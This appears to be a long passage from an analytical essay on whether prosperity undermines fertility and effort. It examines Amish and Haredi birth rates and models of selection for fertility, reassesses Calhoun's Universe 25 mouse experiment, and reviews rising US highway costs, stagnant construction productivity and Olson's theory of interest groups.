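Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of children join the church as young adults. Converts account for almost none of the growth. WYSU (2024), an American radio station, reported higher figures from the historian Steven Nolt, who directs the research centre that makes these estimates: six to seven children per family, with nearly 90 percent joining the church.

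The college says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but growth seems to have slowed, judging by its own figures. Doubling would take 22 years at the average rate since 2017 and 28 years at last year's rate of 2.5 percent. One year's estimate is not very reliable, but if women had five children each and 85 percent of those children stayed Amish, the population would also double roughly every 28 years.

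The Amish trade with one of the world's richest economies, and many run successful farms and workshops, but they reject much of the way of life that usually comes with wealth. They travel by horse and buggy and generally end formal schooling at about 14. As a result, children cost less and start helping earlier, and few mothers have careers to interrupt. These conditions are all the opposite of what Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick mean by modernity. The Amish are good evidence that people can keep birth rates high in a rich country, but we can learn little from them about people who live as most Americans do.

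The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish. Speakers as a whole showed slight signs of limiting births, but those who lived on farms and had no phone showed none, even after age 35. Families that refuse phones are probably also the strictest about contraception, so the comparison doesn't show that phones reduce births.

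According to the same article, Nolt cites a case study in which the share of Amish children who stay in the community has risen over the past century, even as life outside became far more comfortable. If comfort were irresistible, a larger share should have left.

### How selection for fertility works

Groups like these lead some writers to think that low fertility will eventually correct itself. According to the Overcoming Bias blog post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Bryan Caplan is among many who expect this. They argue that people whose inherited traits or upbringing incline them to have more children will make up a growing share of the population over generations, a process called selection for fertility.

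Suppose that half of all women have one child and half have three, so that the average is two. Out of every 200 children, 150 grow up in three-child families. The average child therefore comes from a family of 2.5 children, although the average woman has only two. If children retain 30 percent of the gap between the size of the family they grew up in and the average when they have their own children, the next generation will have 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 children per woman, compared with 2 if they did not resemble their parents. The process then repeats from this higher average.

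People from larger families tend to have more children themselves, but the link is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* recounts an early study of the British aristocracy, which found a correlation of 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no link. In a broader upper-class sample, the correlation was only 0.04. Most later research found that the link held steady or strengthened during the twentieth century, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France it weakened among people born after the mid-1950s.

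In Israel, fertility differs a lot between Jewish groups, so the overall rate changes as their shares of the population change. Haredim make up 5 percent of Israeli Jews aged 65 or over but 29 percent of those under 20. Between 2001–2003 and 2021–2023, fertility among all Jewish women rose by 0.4 children per woman, as the table above shows. Yet no group's rate rose by more than 0.2, and the rates of religious and Haredi women fell. Most of the increase must have come from the growing share of women in the more fertile groups.

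### Two models of recovery

Collins and Page applied this reasoning to the whole world. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, start from the UN's projection method but change what happens after a country's fertility has fallen. The UN method assumed that fertility would then fluctuate around a long-term average. In theirs it changes from one generation to the next according to

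next generation's fertility = f + h² × (θ − f)

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that children come from, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people that genes account for. They set h² at 0.3, in the middle of estimates from studies of twins and other relatives.

They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if births occurred at random and every woman had the same average rate. Under this distribution, θ is always one child more than f. The formula then adds 0.3 children per woman every 30-year generation, or one child per woman every century, however low fertility was initially. Their model projects a world fertility rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion by the end of this century, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the UN method.

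So far American fertility has fallen, from about 1.9 children per woman in 2010–2015, where the model starts, to about 1.6 by 2025. Selection alone should have raised it by roughly 0.1. This doesn't refute the theory, because selection can raise births slowly while something else lowers them faster. Collins and Page explicitly assume that no new way of life will lower fertility, and they mention robotics, artificial intelligence and very attractive virtual reality as developments that might break that assumption.

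Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled what happens to fertility when new ways of life arrive. In their model, people inherit preferences from their parents but can copy lifestyles from anyone they see. As Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80 percent would prefer a life with few children at the start, but nobody lives that way, so they have no example to follow. Once a few people do, the lifestyle spreads quickly and births fall sharply. The minority who prefer large families then make up a larger share of each generation, until average fertility rises again.

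In the second version of the model, culture keeps producing new lifestyles with few children. Some people who resisted the last one adopt the next, so fertility stays low, but only as long as new ones keep appearing.

Collins and Page argue that the families now growing fastest have already lived through most of the novelties of the last two centuries, including contraception, office careers, television and smartphones, so lowering their birth rates would take a new kind of temptation. This seems right for the Amish, who have resisted more temptations than almost any other group. It is less clearly true of religious Israelis, whose fertility fell from 4.3 to 3.7 children per woman in about four years.

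### When children leave or have fewer children

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that a fertile group can fail to grow even if its children do tend to have large families. Leaving aside anyone who joins from outside, the group grows only if

share of children who stay × daughters per woman > 1

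In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters keep the group's way of life. That leaves 0.96 daughters in the group per woman, so the group cannot replace itself without recruits. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group, but the whole population still shrinks.

By the same arithmetic, the population in the example shrinks by only about 1 percent per generation, and it would grow if 85 percent stayed instead of 80. Real high-fertility groups are much further from decline. A group with 6.2 children per woman can lose almost two-thirds of its young people without shrinking. Haredi society loses about 13.5 percent, according to Regev and Miletzky.

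The more serious half of the objection is that high-fertility groups are having fewer children too. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries. It was also falling in each of 16 groups within India, which they separated by region, religion, schooling and whether people lived in towns. In the United States, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children over their lifetimes than their counterparts born in the 1940s.

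None of these groups is as separate from the modern world as the Amish, so their decline may not predict what the Amish will do. But it shows that a group that has more children than its neighbours today may not stay above replacement.

### From 400,000 people to 10 billion

Exponential growth makes small differences very important. A population of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years would reach 10 billion in about 290 years, because growing 25,000-fold takes log₂(25,000), or about 14.6, doublings.

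The Amish doubling time of 20 years already accounts for young people who leave. The table shows what happens if a further fifth of each generation leaves, or if fertility falls by a tenth per generation. With a generation of 28 years, the population initially grows 2.64-fold per generation, equivalent to about 6.5 children per woman with 85 percent of them staying.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
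| Numbers double every 20 years | 10 billion after about 290 years |
| Numbers double every 28 years, the latest Amish rate | 10 billion after about 410 years |
| As in the first row, but another fifth of each generation leaves | 10 billion after about 380 years |
| As in the first row, but fertility falls by a tenth each generation | A peak of about 57 million after 280 years, then decline |
| Another fifth leaves and fertility falls by a tenth each generation | A peak of about 8 million after 220 years, then decline |

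People leaving at a steady rate would delay the result by 90 years, but a slow, continuing fall in fertility would prevent it, because fertility would eventually drop below replacement. A fall of a tenth per generation is not an extreme assumption, since Haredi fertility fell by about that much in the two decades after 2001–2003. The decline would no longer prevent the result if fertility levelled off at, say, four children, but whether it will cannot be determined from the arithmetic.

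Regev and Miletzky made a similar calculation for Haredim, starting from 1.31 million people in 2025. Births and deaths alone would make the group grow by 3.85 percent a year, but people leaving and joining lower the rate to 3.45 percent. Over 40 years, that difference reduces the projected population from about 5.9 million to 5.1 million. If Haredi women average five children instead of 6.2, the projection drops to 3.8 million, or 18 percent of Israelis, compared with 32 percent in the official forecast. It would be lower still if younger Haredi women average 4.3 children, as Weinreb projects.

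### Wealth and norms

The Israeli figures show that a prosperous people can go on replacing itself, which disproves the strongest version of the claim about births. Religious Jews outside the Haredi community have had well over three children per woman for more than 40 years, while Israel became one of the world's richer countries. Haredi fertility rose during the first half of that period.

Wealth might still reduce births in every group, with strong norms more than making up for it in a few. Comparing Haredim with Swedes can't rule this out, because the two groups differ in almost every way, not only in income. The lottery studies are better evidence, and they found that extra money raised births slightly or left them unchanged. The evidence as a whole suggests that norms counteract something else that usually accompanies wealth, such as long schooling, demanding careers or the attractions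 of a life without children.

Keeping birth rates high amid prosperity seems to take considerable effort. The Amish and the Haredim run their own schools, marry young, and limit contact with outsiders and outside technology. Secular Israelis do none of this, and they are the group whose birth rate Weinreb expects to fall well below replacement.

Humanity would dwindle away through low births only if every high-fertility group abandoned its norms or failed to keep its children in the group, and no new group took its place. That seems unlikely, but selection for high fertility offers little protection against a long decline before any recovery. The Amish and Israel's Haredim together make up fewer than one in 4,000 of the world's people, so even at their present growth rates, their births would take many generations to offset a fall among everyone else.

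## Calhoun's mouse experiment

The Amish and the Haredim have kept having large families in rich countries. The best-known counterexample is a colony of laboratory mice that died out even though it never ran short of food. John B. Calhoun, an animal ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, started the colony, Universe 25, in Maryland in July 1968. Many writers have since cited its extinction as proof that abundance destroys the will to reproduce.

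### From eight mice to 2,200 to none

Calhoun described the colony in *Death Squared* (1973). He started it with four healthy pairs of BALB/c mice, an inbred white laboratory strain, in a square pen 2.57 metres across. The mice could climb partway up the walls but could not escape. Low partitions divided the floor into 16 segments. The pen had no predators, and its nest boxes had room for 3,840 mice. The feeders could have supplied about 9,500, according to *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (2026).

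| Days since the start | Date at the end | Mice at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–104 | October 1968 | 8 adults and their first litters | The founders settled in |
| 104–315 | May 1969 | 620 | Numbers doubled every 55 days |
| 315–560 | January 1970 | 2,200 | Doubling slowed to every 145 days |
| 560–1,440 | June 1972 | 122 | No pup born after about day 600 survived, and the last pregnancy came at about day 920 |

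Calhoun published his paper before the colony died out, but he expected from the death rate that the last male would die in May 1973. The colony was extinct by that spring, according to *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022), a history of the experiment in the magazine *Distillations*.

When growth slowed in May 1969, the colony had about 150 adults in 14 social groups and about 470 younger mice. Most of those young would have died or moved away in the wild, but in the pen they survived, and soon adult males far outnumbered the territories. Males that lost fights gathered in the middle of the floor, covered in bites, and sometimes brawled. Males that held territories faced so many challengers that some stopped defending them.

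Nursing females then had to fight off intruders themselves. Many drove their pups out of the nest too early, and some attacked the pups or abandoned them while moving to another box. Pups that survived often grew into adults that did not court or mate. Some females lived alone in empty nest boxes. Calhoun called the withdrawn males "the beautiful ones", because they did little except eat, drink, sleep and groom, and had no scars.

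Reproduction failed in two ways. The earlier females continued to have litters but could not keep them alive, while many mice born later never mated. Only the later failure looks like a lost desire to reproduce, and those mice had grown up amid violence and neglect.

### How an overcrowding story became one about comfort

The first people to cite Calhoun's rodent experiments were worried about too many births. Ramsden and Adams (2008), in *Escaping the Laboratory*, trace his fame to a 1962 Scientific American article about crowded rats. The article introduced the "behavioral sink", in which rats became so used to eating in company that they crowded around the same feeder. About 80 percent of infants died in badly overcrowded pens without a sink, and 96 percent died in pens with one. Most retellings omit that Calhoun could prevent the sink by changing how the rats fed. The journalist Tom Wolfe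 applied the term "behavioral sink" to New York, and a US senator cited Calhoun in 1971 when urging the government to consider population growth.

As birth rates fell, people began to treat the same research as a warning about comfort. *John B. Calhoun’s Mouse Utopia Experiment and Reflections on the Welfare State* (2020), published by the American free-market foundation FEE, begins with park signs that tell visitors not to feed the animals because feeding makes them dependent. The Aquila Report, a Presbyterian news site, republished the essay under the line that without necessity "life ceases to have purpose".

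Calhoun encouraged such readings. He called his pens utopias, wrote about them in the language of the Book of Revelation, and told an interviewer in 1971, "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind."

But Calhoun's explanation was about social contact and social roles, and plentiful food mattered mainly because it let numbers grow. He thought rats and humans could cope with only a limited number of meaningful relationships, and put the best group size at twelve for both. In larger groups, animals kept meeting others they could not avoid, and became aggressive or withdrew. According to Adams and Ramsden (2017), he always maintained that the cause was badly divided space, not density itself. In the 1973 paper, he added that violence and social breakdown follow when far more young animals want a place in society than there are places. He saw no reason this could not happen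 to people.

Calhoun did not think people were doomed either. He opposed laws to limit family size because he believed that growing human populations invent new roles and new ways of organising themselves. He liked to cite some low-ranking rats in an early pen that packed the loose soil from their burrows into a ball and rolled it out, instead of carrying it out bit by bit like other rats. In much of his later work, he tried to design pens in which crowded rodents would cooperate.

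### Plenty of food from the first day

The timing doesn't fit the idea that abundance stopped the mice from breeding. They had as much to eat in early 1969, when their numbers were doubling every 55 days, as in 1970, when their pups were dying. But there were many more mice in 1970. At the peak, each had about 30 square centimetres of floor, roughly half the area of a playing card, plus whatever room it could find on the walls and in the nest boxes.

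Comfort might act slowly and harm only the generations raised in it. Universe 25 can't rule this out, because the later generations were also the crowded ones. To separate the effects of comfort and crowding, Calhoun would have needed a second colony with the same food but with the surplus young regularly removed, and he did not report one.

Laboratory breeders routinely do something very similar. BALB/c mice have had unlimited food and no predators for about a century, and they still reproduce, because breeders keep moving the young to new cages. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that abundance alone makes mice stop breeding, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

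Other evidence suggests that crowding affects the reproductive organs of mice. *Stress Varies Along the Social Density Continuum*, a review of animal research, describes early work by the ecologist John Christian, who found that males in denser populations had lighter testes and heavier adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. The number of mice seemed to matter more than the space they had.

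The claim that the mice lacked challenges is even weaker. As Distillations points out, most of them faced far more competition than they would have in the wild. A male in Universe 25 had free meals but had to fight many rivals for a place to breed. In that respect, the mice were more like South Korean students competing for a fixed number of university places than like idle heirs.

### Walls, genes and germs

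Confinement probably caused much of the harm in Universe 25. A wild mouse that loses a fight can leave and settle elsewhere, which reduces the pressure on the mice that stay. Calhoun's enclosure had abundant food and no predators, but the mice also needed a way to leave, and they had none. People living with AI-driven abundance might lack some things too, but they would not necessarily be confined.

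*Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, an essay on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, argues that genes or disease could have caused the collapse. The colony had almost no genetic variety because its eight founders came from a single strain, and harmful mutations may have built up because so few young died. Calhoun thought some mutation had probably occurred. About a dozen mice ran in circles, though he noted that an infection could also cause that.

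The genetic explanation also has problems. BALB/c mice were already thoroughly inbred, yet ordinary colonies of them survive. Adams and Ramsden describe the last survivors as only three or four generations removed from the founders, which leaves little time for mutations to accumulate, and the essay concedes that there may not have been enough generations. The lack of genetic variety matters more because it means the colony shows only how one strain reacted to crowding, and a different strain might have reacted differently.

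Disease is harder to dismiss. Calhoun started with healthy mice, but his team cleaned the pen only every six to eight weeks and never sterilised anything. Infections spread easily in a crowd, and some cause sterility. Calhoun considered disease unimportant because adult mice survived so well. But he does not seem to have tested for it, and he apparently kept few samples that could be tested now.

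Age may explain why the mice did not resume breeding after their numbers fell, which many accounts treat as a sign of permanent psychological damage. By June 1972 each survivor had about 18 times as much floor space as at the peak. But no pup born after day 600 had lived, so all the survivors were more than two years old, well past the age at which female mice normally breed. The pen was probably still crowded for most of the time they could have bred.

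### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody has repeated Universe 25 exactly. The name implies at least 24 earlier pens, and Calhoun published full results for very few of them. In his first large enclosure, a quarter-acre outdoor pen that he thought could house 5,000 rats, the population levelled off at about 150, never exceeded 200 in two years, and did not collapse.

*Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* found two studies by other researchers that come close to a replication, and neither ended in extinction. Kessler's 1966 thesis, which predates Universe 25, used four strains of mice instead of one. His two crowded populations grew until each mouse had less than three square inches (about 19 square centimetres) of space, which seems to be even more crowded than Universe 25. Pregnancies became rare, many infants died, and Kessler saw social withdrawal and unusual sexual behaviour. But the adults stayed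 healthy and the populations stayed stable. When he moved mice to less crowded pens, or connected their pen to others, they could reproduce again.

Hammock's 1971 study used another strain of mice. A pilot colony developed some of the problems Calhoun had described, but the main colony stopped growing at a low density, mostly because adults killed and ate the young. When Hammock removed some of the mice, the population recovered.

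Calhoun's own attempts to move survivors into better conditions went worse. The mice he moved had few pups, and many females did not become pregnant even with normal males. A bad upbringing may have harmed them permanently, but infection or defective genes would have had the same effect. Calhoun didn't try raising pups from a failing colony with healthy foster mothers, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

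More recent work does not settle the matter. The 2026 modelling study is a computer simulation of Calhoun's colony, so its results depend on the rules programmed into it. *Effects of Varied Housing Density on a Hybrid Mouse Strain* followed mice housed three to twelve to a cage for 20 months and found no link between density and deaths, but the researchers did not let the mice breed. It seems fair to conclude that severe crowding can stop a mouse population from growing. Whether it normally leads to extinction is unknown, though the little evidence from other researchers suggests that it doesn't.

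### Crowded people

Calhoun's rat experiments led many psychologists to look for similar effects in humans. Jonathan Freedman, at Stanford and later Columbia, gave groups of students the same tasks in large and small rooms and measured their stress, aggression and competitiveness. According to Ramsden's *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell*, Freedman reported in 1975 that density had no appreciable harmful effect. Kirkus Reviews' *Crowding and Behavior* describes his theory that crowding intensifies whatever is already there, making a friendly group friendlier and a hostile one more hostile.

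Freedman's result did not hold for every task. In *Density does affect task performance*, Paulus ran three experiments with 236 students and found that they did worse in larger groups and when they were closer together. Smaller rooms lowered performance only among men. *Close Encounters of the Stressful Kind* reviews a mixed set of studies in which crowding generally made people worse at complex tasks but not at simple ones.

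The psychologist Andrew Baum objected that a few hours in a small room is a poor imitation of a lifetime in a pen. He studied students who lived in crowded dormitories for months, comparing buildings with long shared corridors to buildings divided into small suites. He found harmful effects of crowding, but also evidence that a better layout could reduce them. This supports Calhoun's view that the arrangement of space matters, though the students' problems were much less severe than social collapse.

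Surveys of cities gave inconsistent answers. *Population Density and Pathology* (Galle, Gove and McPherson, 1972) compared districts of Chicago and found that people per acre explained little about social problems after accounting for class and ethnicity. People per room was more closely linked to those problems, but crowded homes are usually poor homes, and it is difficult to fully separate the effects of crowding from those of poverty.

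Higher population density seems to go with fewer births. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* (2024), which covers 23 countries, cites several studies that found this, although the link varies with people's income and sex. One of those studies, by David de la Croix and Paula Gobbi, used data on about half a million women in 44 developing countries. They estimated that a rise from 10 to 1,000 people per square kilometre goes with about 0.7 fewer children per woman, and that women in denser places marry and have their first child later.

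Those women were not behaving like Calhoun's mice. A common explanation for lower birth rates in crowded places is that tougher competition leads people to spend longer on education and put more into each child. The mice had litters and let them die, whereas infant mortality in rich countries is very low. If density does lower human births, the effect should weaken as a population shrinks, which would help the population level off before it reached zero.

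### When there are no roles left to fill

Calhoun's own version of the analogy is much better than the one about comfort. He argued that a population may collapse when its young grow up to find every useful role taken. Exclusion would cause the collapse, and food would matter only because it kept the excluded alive. This version fits the sequence of events in Universe 25, and people could conceivably face something similar if AI took over most of their work.

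The comparison still has a weak point. A male mouse almost had to hold a territory to become a father, so a shortage of territories directly prevented breeding, whereas a person without a job can still be a parent. Losing work would lower births in the same way only if people needed a job, or the standing that comes with one, to find a partner. The Swedish lottery data provide some evidence of this, since money helped poorer men marry, but those men may have needed the money more than the standing.

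To test whether a lack of roles made the mice stop breeding, researchers would need several colonies with the same food and density but different numbers of defensible territories. If so, colonies with more territories should keep breeding, and removing some dominant males should lead younger ones to take their places and mate. Researchers would also need to use several strains, check for disease and follow every colony to the end.

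The most useful human evidence would come from communities that lost their work but kept their incomes, so that poverty could not explain what followed. If losing work itself discourages reproduction, births should fall more there than in similar places that kept their jobs. The claim of collapse also requires that people raised in these communities keep having small families after new roles become available. Kessler's mice bred again once they had somewhere to go, which is a reason to doubt that people would behave this way.

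## The United States since the 1960s: a richer country that builds more slowly

American construction is a better guide than Calhoun's mice to whether prosperity weakens effort or institutions, because the mice had nothing to build. Miles of road and finished houses are also easy to count. Real income per person in the United States doubled between 1956 and 1993. Over roughly the same period, the country began paying far more for each mile of highway, and its builders stopped getting faster at putting up houses.

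### Three times the price for a mile of highway

Congress agreed in 1956 to pay for most of the Interstate Highway System, a national network of motorways. In *Infrastructure Costs* (2021), Brooks and Liscow compared each state's spending on new Interstates with the miles it opened, up to 1993. Federal standards kept these roads fairly uniform, so miles from different decades can be compared. In 2016 dollars, the cost per mile rose from about $8.5 million in 1958–1963 to about $24.5 million in the mid-1980s.

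The increase hardly changed when the two economists controlled for slope, water and population density, which suggests that it didn't happen because states built the easy miles first and left the swamps and cities until last. If anything, states started where traffic was worst.

Costs began to climb around 1970, so Brooks and Liscow compared the periods before and after that year. With geography taken into account, the average mile cost $5.9 million more in the later period. They split this increase with a standard formula:

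change in cost = b(before) × [X(after) − X(before)] + X(after) × [b(after) − b(before)]

X is a possible cause, such as family income, and b is how strongly costs rise with X. The first part is the increase we would expect from the change in X if the old relationship had continued. The rest comes from a change in that relationship. The table gives the first part as a share of the total increase.

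| Possible cause | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Construction wages | About 6 percent, which could be chance |
| Family income | 31 percent |
| Home values | 51 percent |
| Income and home values together | 53 percent |
| Lawsuits about land use | 38 percent |
| Income, home values and lawsuits together | 65 percent |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Elsewhere in the paper, Brooks and Liscow estimate the share for lawsuits at about a quarter. Prices of materials barely rose faster than inflation, and land was too small a part of the budget to matter much. Builders were therefore using more labour and materials per mile rather than paying much more for each unit.

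Some of the extra work is visible from the road. The United States had almost no noise walls before the early 1970s, then built more nearly every year. The share of Interstate miles with an elevated section rose by 28 percent, and routes became less direct. In suburban Detroit, the second leg of Interstate 696 cost three times as much as the first. Residents had fought it for decades because it would split a mainly Jewish neighbourhood. The state eventually sank the road below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant.

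Brooks and Liscow call the change behind such compromises "citizen voice". From the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, Congress passed at least 11 significant laws that required officials to consider citizens' concerns. One of them, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, requires an environmental review of projects with significant federal funding. A 1971 Supreme Court decision made it easier to challenge government agencies in court. States with higher incomes began to pay significantly more per mile only after 1970, and the link between income and spending per mile grew stronger over time.

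That last result suggests that wealth raised costs only after people had the legal means to use it. The result is also somewhat at odds with the table, which relies on relationships from before 1970, and Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that their two methods disagree. The claim that income and home values explain half the increase is best treated as describing a correlation.

A more expensive road may also be a better one. People who live beside a highway value quiet, and richer people can afford more of it, much as Becker expected richer parents to spend more on each child. But the people who wanted noise walls rarely paid for them. The federal government covered 90 percent of the cost of an Interstate, so a wall costing $2 million a mile would have cost the state $200,000 a mile. Brooks and Liscow can't tell how much of the extra spending was worthwhile.

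### Fewer houses per worker

The problem extends well beyond roads. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculate that value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added, adjusted here for inflation, is the value of what an industry produces minus the materials and services it buys from others. Across the whole economy, value added per worker almost quadrupled between 1950 and 2020.

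The adjustment for inflation may exaggerate the decline. After 1970 the official price index for construction rose by 5.5 percent a year, against 3.4 percent for the economy as a whole. If the index misses improvements such as better insulation, it counts their cost as inflation and understates output. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the economy-wide index instead, the fall in productivity disappeared. That doesn't prove the construction index wrong, because prices would also rise quickly if builders had become less efficient.

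Counting houses is a way to measure construction productivity without a price index. American builders completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Because houses were getting bigger, floor area per employee still grew by 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy.

Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, also find that productivity growth is weak even with generous allowances for unmeasured quality. Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng gives measurement a larger role. She estimates that better statistics would show construction productivity falling by 0.3 percent a year between 1990 and 2024, instead of 1.0 percent. Bad measurement may explain much of the decline, but it doesn't explain why productivity failed to rise as it did in other industries.

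Construction has also done badly in other countries. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, attributes much of this to the nature of the work. Every site has its own soil, slope and weather, and the United States has around 20,000 authorities that issue building permits. A factory that makes parts of houses can serve only customers within about a day's drive, and the parts must be strong enough to survive the journey. Materials such as lumber and drywall are already about as cheap as manufactured goods get.

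American builders once overcame these difficulties. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that the number of homes built per worker stagnated from 1900 to 1940, boomed after the Second World War and plummeted after 1970. The boom counts against the idea that wealth itself weakens the ability to build, because Americans were growing richer very quickly at the time.

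D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use rules for ending the boom. They argue that strict rules make it hard to get large developments approved, so builders take on small ones and stay small themselves. According to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025), a summary of their research, firms with more than 500 employees build over four times as many homes per worker as the smallest firms. The largest 1 percent of projects accounted for 37 percent of new homes in 1950–51 but only 24 percent in 2018–19. Because efficient firms also tend to grow, the researchers assume that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. On that assumption, homebuilding would be about 60 percent more productive if its firms were as large as those in manufacturing.

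Garcia and Molloy's local figures show that productivity fell most where housing supply was tight, especially where permits took a long time, which supports the emphasis on rules. Peng estimates that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to American construction productivity since 1965, and that tighter regulation has subtracted 0.7. The exact numbers depend on comparisons between very different countries, but they suggest that rules and slow innovation both matter.

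### Olson's theory of ageing societies

The economist Mancur Olson offered a general explanation for this kind of slowdown in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Heckelman recounts in *Explaining the rain* that Olson began with the difficulty of getting people to act together. Everybody benefits from a faster-growing economy, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so few people bother to lobby for one. A small group that wants a subsidy or protection from competitors can keep the benefits for its members and can more easily see who isn't helping.

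The incentive is easy to put into symbols. Suppose a group's members earn a share s of national income, and a rule would transfer an amount R to them while reducing the whole country's income by L. The members bear only their share of that loss, so the rule benefits them whenever

R > s × L

A group with 1 percent of national income gains from any rule that costs the country less than 100 times what the group receives, while a group with half of national income gains only if the cost is less than twice what it receives. Olson therefore thought very broad organisations, such as a union covering most of a country's workers, did less harm than narrow ones.

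Interest groups take a long time to organise and rarely disband, so a stable country accumulates more and more of them. Each defends an arrangement that suits its members. The groups resist new methods that threaten these arrangements, so the economy adapts more slowly. Olson called this "institutional sclerosis".

His best-known example was the period after the Second World War. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of the old unions, cartels and lobbies in Germany and Japan, and both economies then grew extremely fast. Britain won the war, kept its craft unions, trade associations and professional bodies, and grew much more slowly.

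The comparison doesn't prove much. Germany and Japan had skilled workers and ruined factories, so they would probably have grown quickly for a while whatever happened to their lobbies. Later events fit the theory only partly. Japan's economy stagnated after 1990, following 45 years of stability, as Olson might have predicted. But Britain's economy improved relative to its neighbours' in the 1980s without the country losing a war, after an elected government curbed its unions.

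Olson's theory is also about stability, not wealth. It predicts that a poor country that stayed peaceful for two centuries would develop sclerosis too. The theory supports the claim that prosperity damages institutions only if wealth itself produces interest groups.

### What the statistical tests found

There is some evidence that affluence leads to more interest groups. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, compared 21 rich democracies and found more interest groups in the more economically developed ones, but no detectable effect from how long a country had been stable. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Determinants of Interest Group Formation*, found that both stability and development contributed. Nownes and Neeley, in *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation*, surveyed 60 founders of American public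 interest groups and identified the spread of affluence as one of the important causes. This makes sense, since richer people can more easily pay membership fees, hire lawyers and free up their evenings.

It is harder to establish whether the groups then slow growth. A 2011 study by Coates, Heckelman and Wilson, reproduced in Lewis's *Costs and Benefits* (2011), found that countries with more groups grew more slowly, accumulated less capital and had weaker productivity growth. Lane and Ersson's *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (1986) also reported support for Olson among rich countries.

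Olson's statistical evidence came from American states. He measured a state's age from the date it joined the Union or, for the defeated Confederate states, from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more union members and slower income growth. But the southern states he counted as young were also poor, which gave them more room to catch up. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, repeated the test on data from the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured interest groups in the states more thoroughly and found effects quite different from those Olson expected. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?*, Brace, Cohen and colleagues debate whether Gray and Lowery's model was sound.

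A more recent paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, seems to support Olson's theory, but its method comes close to assuming that he was right. *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* estimates that a 10 percent increase in a state's regulatory restrictions lowers its yearly growth by about one-seventh. The estimate is based on using a state's age to predict how much regulation it has, which gives the right answer only if age affects growth only through regulation.

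Heckelman judged in 2007 that the evidence, on the whole, supported Olson's theory. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, pooled the tests, found that they disagreed, and suggested that the theory was too complex for this kind of statistics. National growth rates are a fairly crude test because they also depend on wars, oil prices and catching up with richer countries. The theory better explains a single project such as I-696, where a few thousand residents had a great deal at stake and taxpayers across the country shared the cost.

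### Fewer new firms, fewer moves and more expensive ideas

Some writers see a loss of energy across American life, beyond construction. According to Census Bureau figures, about one American firm in eight was less than a year old around 1980, compared with roughly one in twelve in the 2010s. About a fifth of Americans moved each year in the early 1960s, but only about one in twelve did by the early 2020s.

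Research has become less productive too, at least per researcher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers increases, each researcher must be contributing less. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper, estimates that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. The paper's data end before AI systems began doing a serious share of research, so the trend may not continue.

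These figures, sometimes cited as evidence of decline, are poor evidence of a weaker will, because a society that hires 18 times as many people to solve a problem still wants to solve it.

### Complacency and decadence

Tyler Cowen has given two accounts of the slowdown. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as free land and the easiest technological breakthroughs. In *The Complacent Class* (2017), he put more of the blame on Americans themselves, arguing that they had become more averse to risk and were using their wealth and the internet to settle among people like themselves. He argued that they were also moving less, starting fewer firms and resisting new building nearby. He thought this calm would eventually break down, because a society that avoids change gets worse at dealing with crises.

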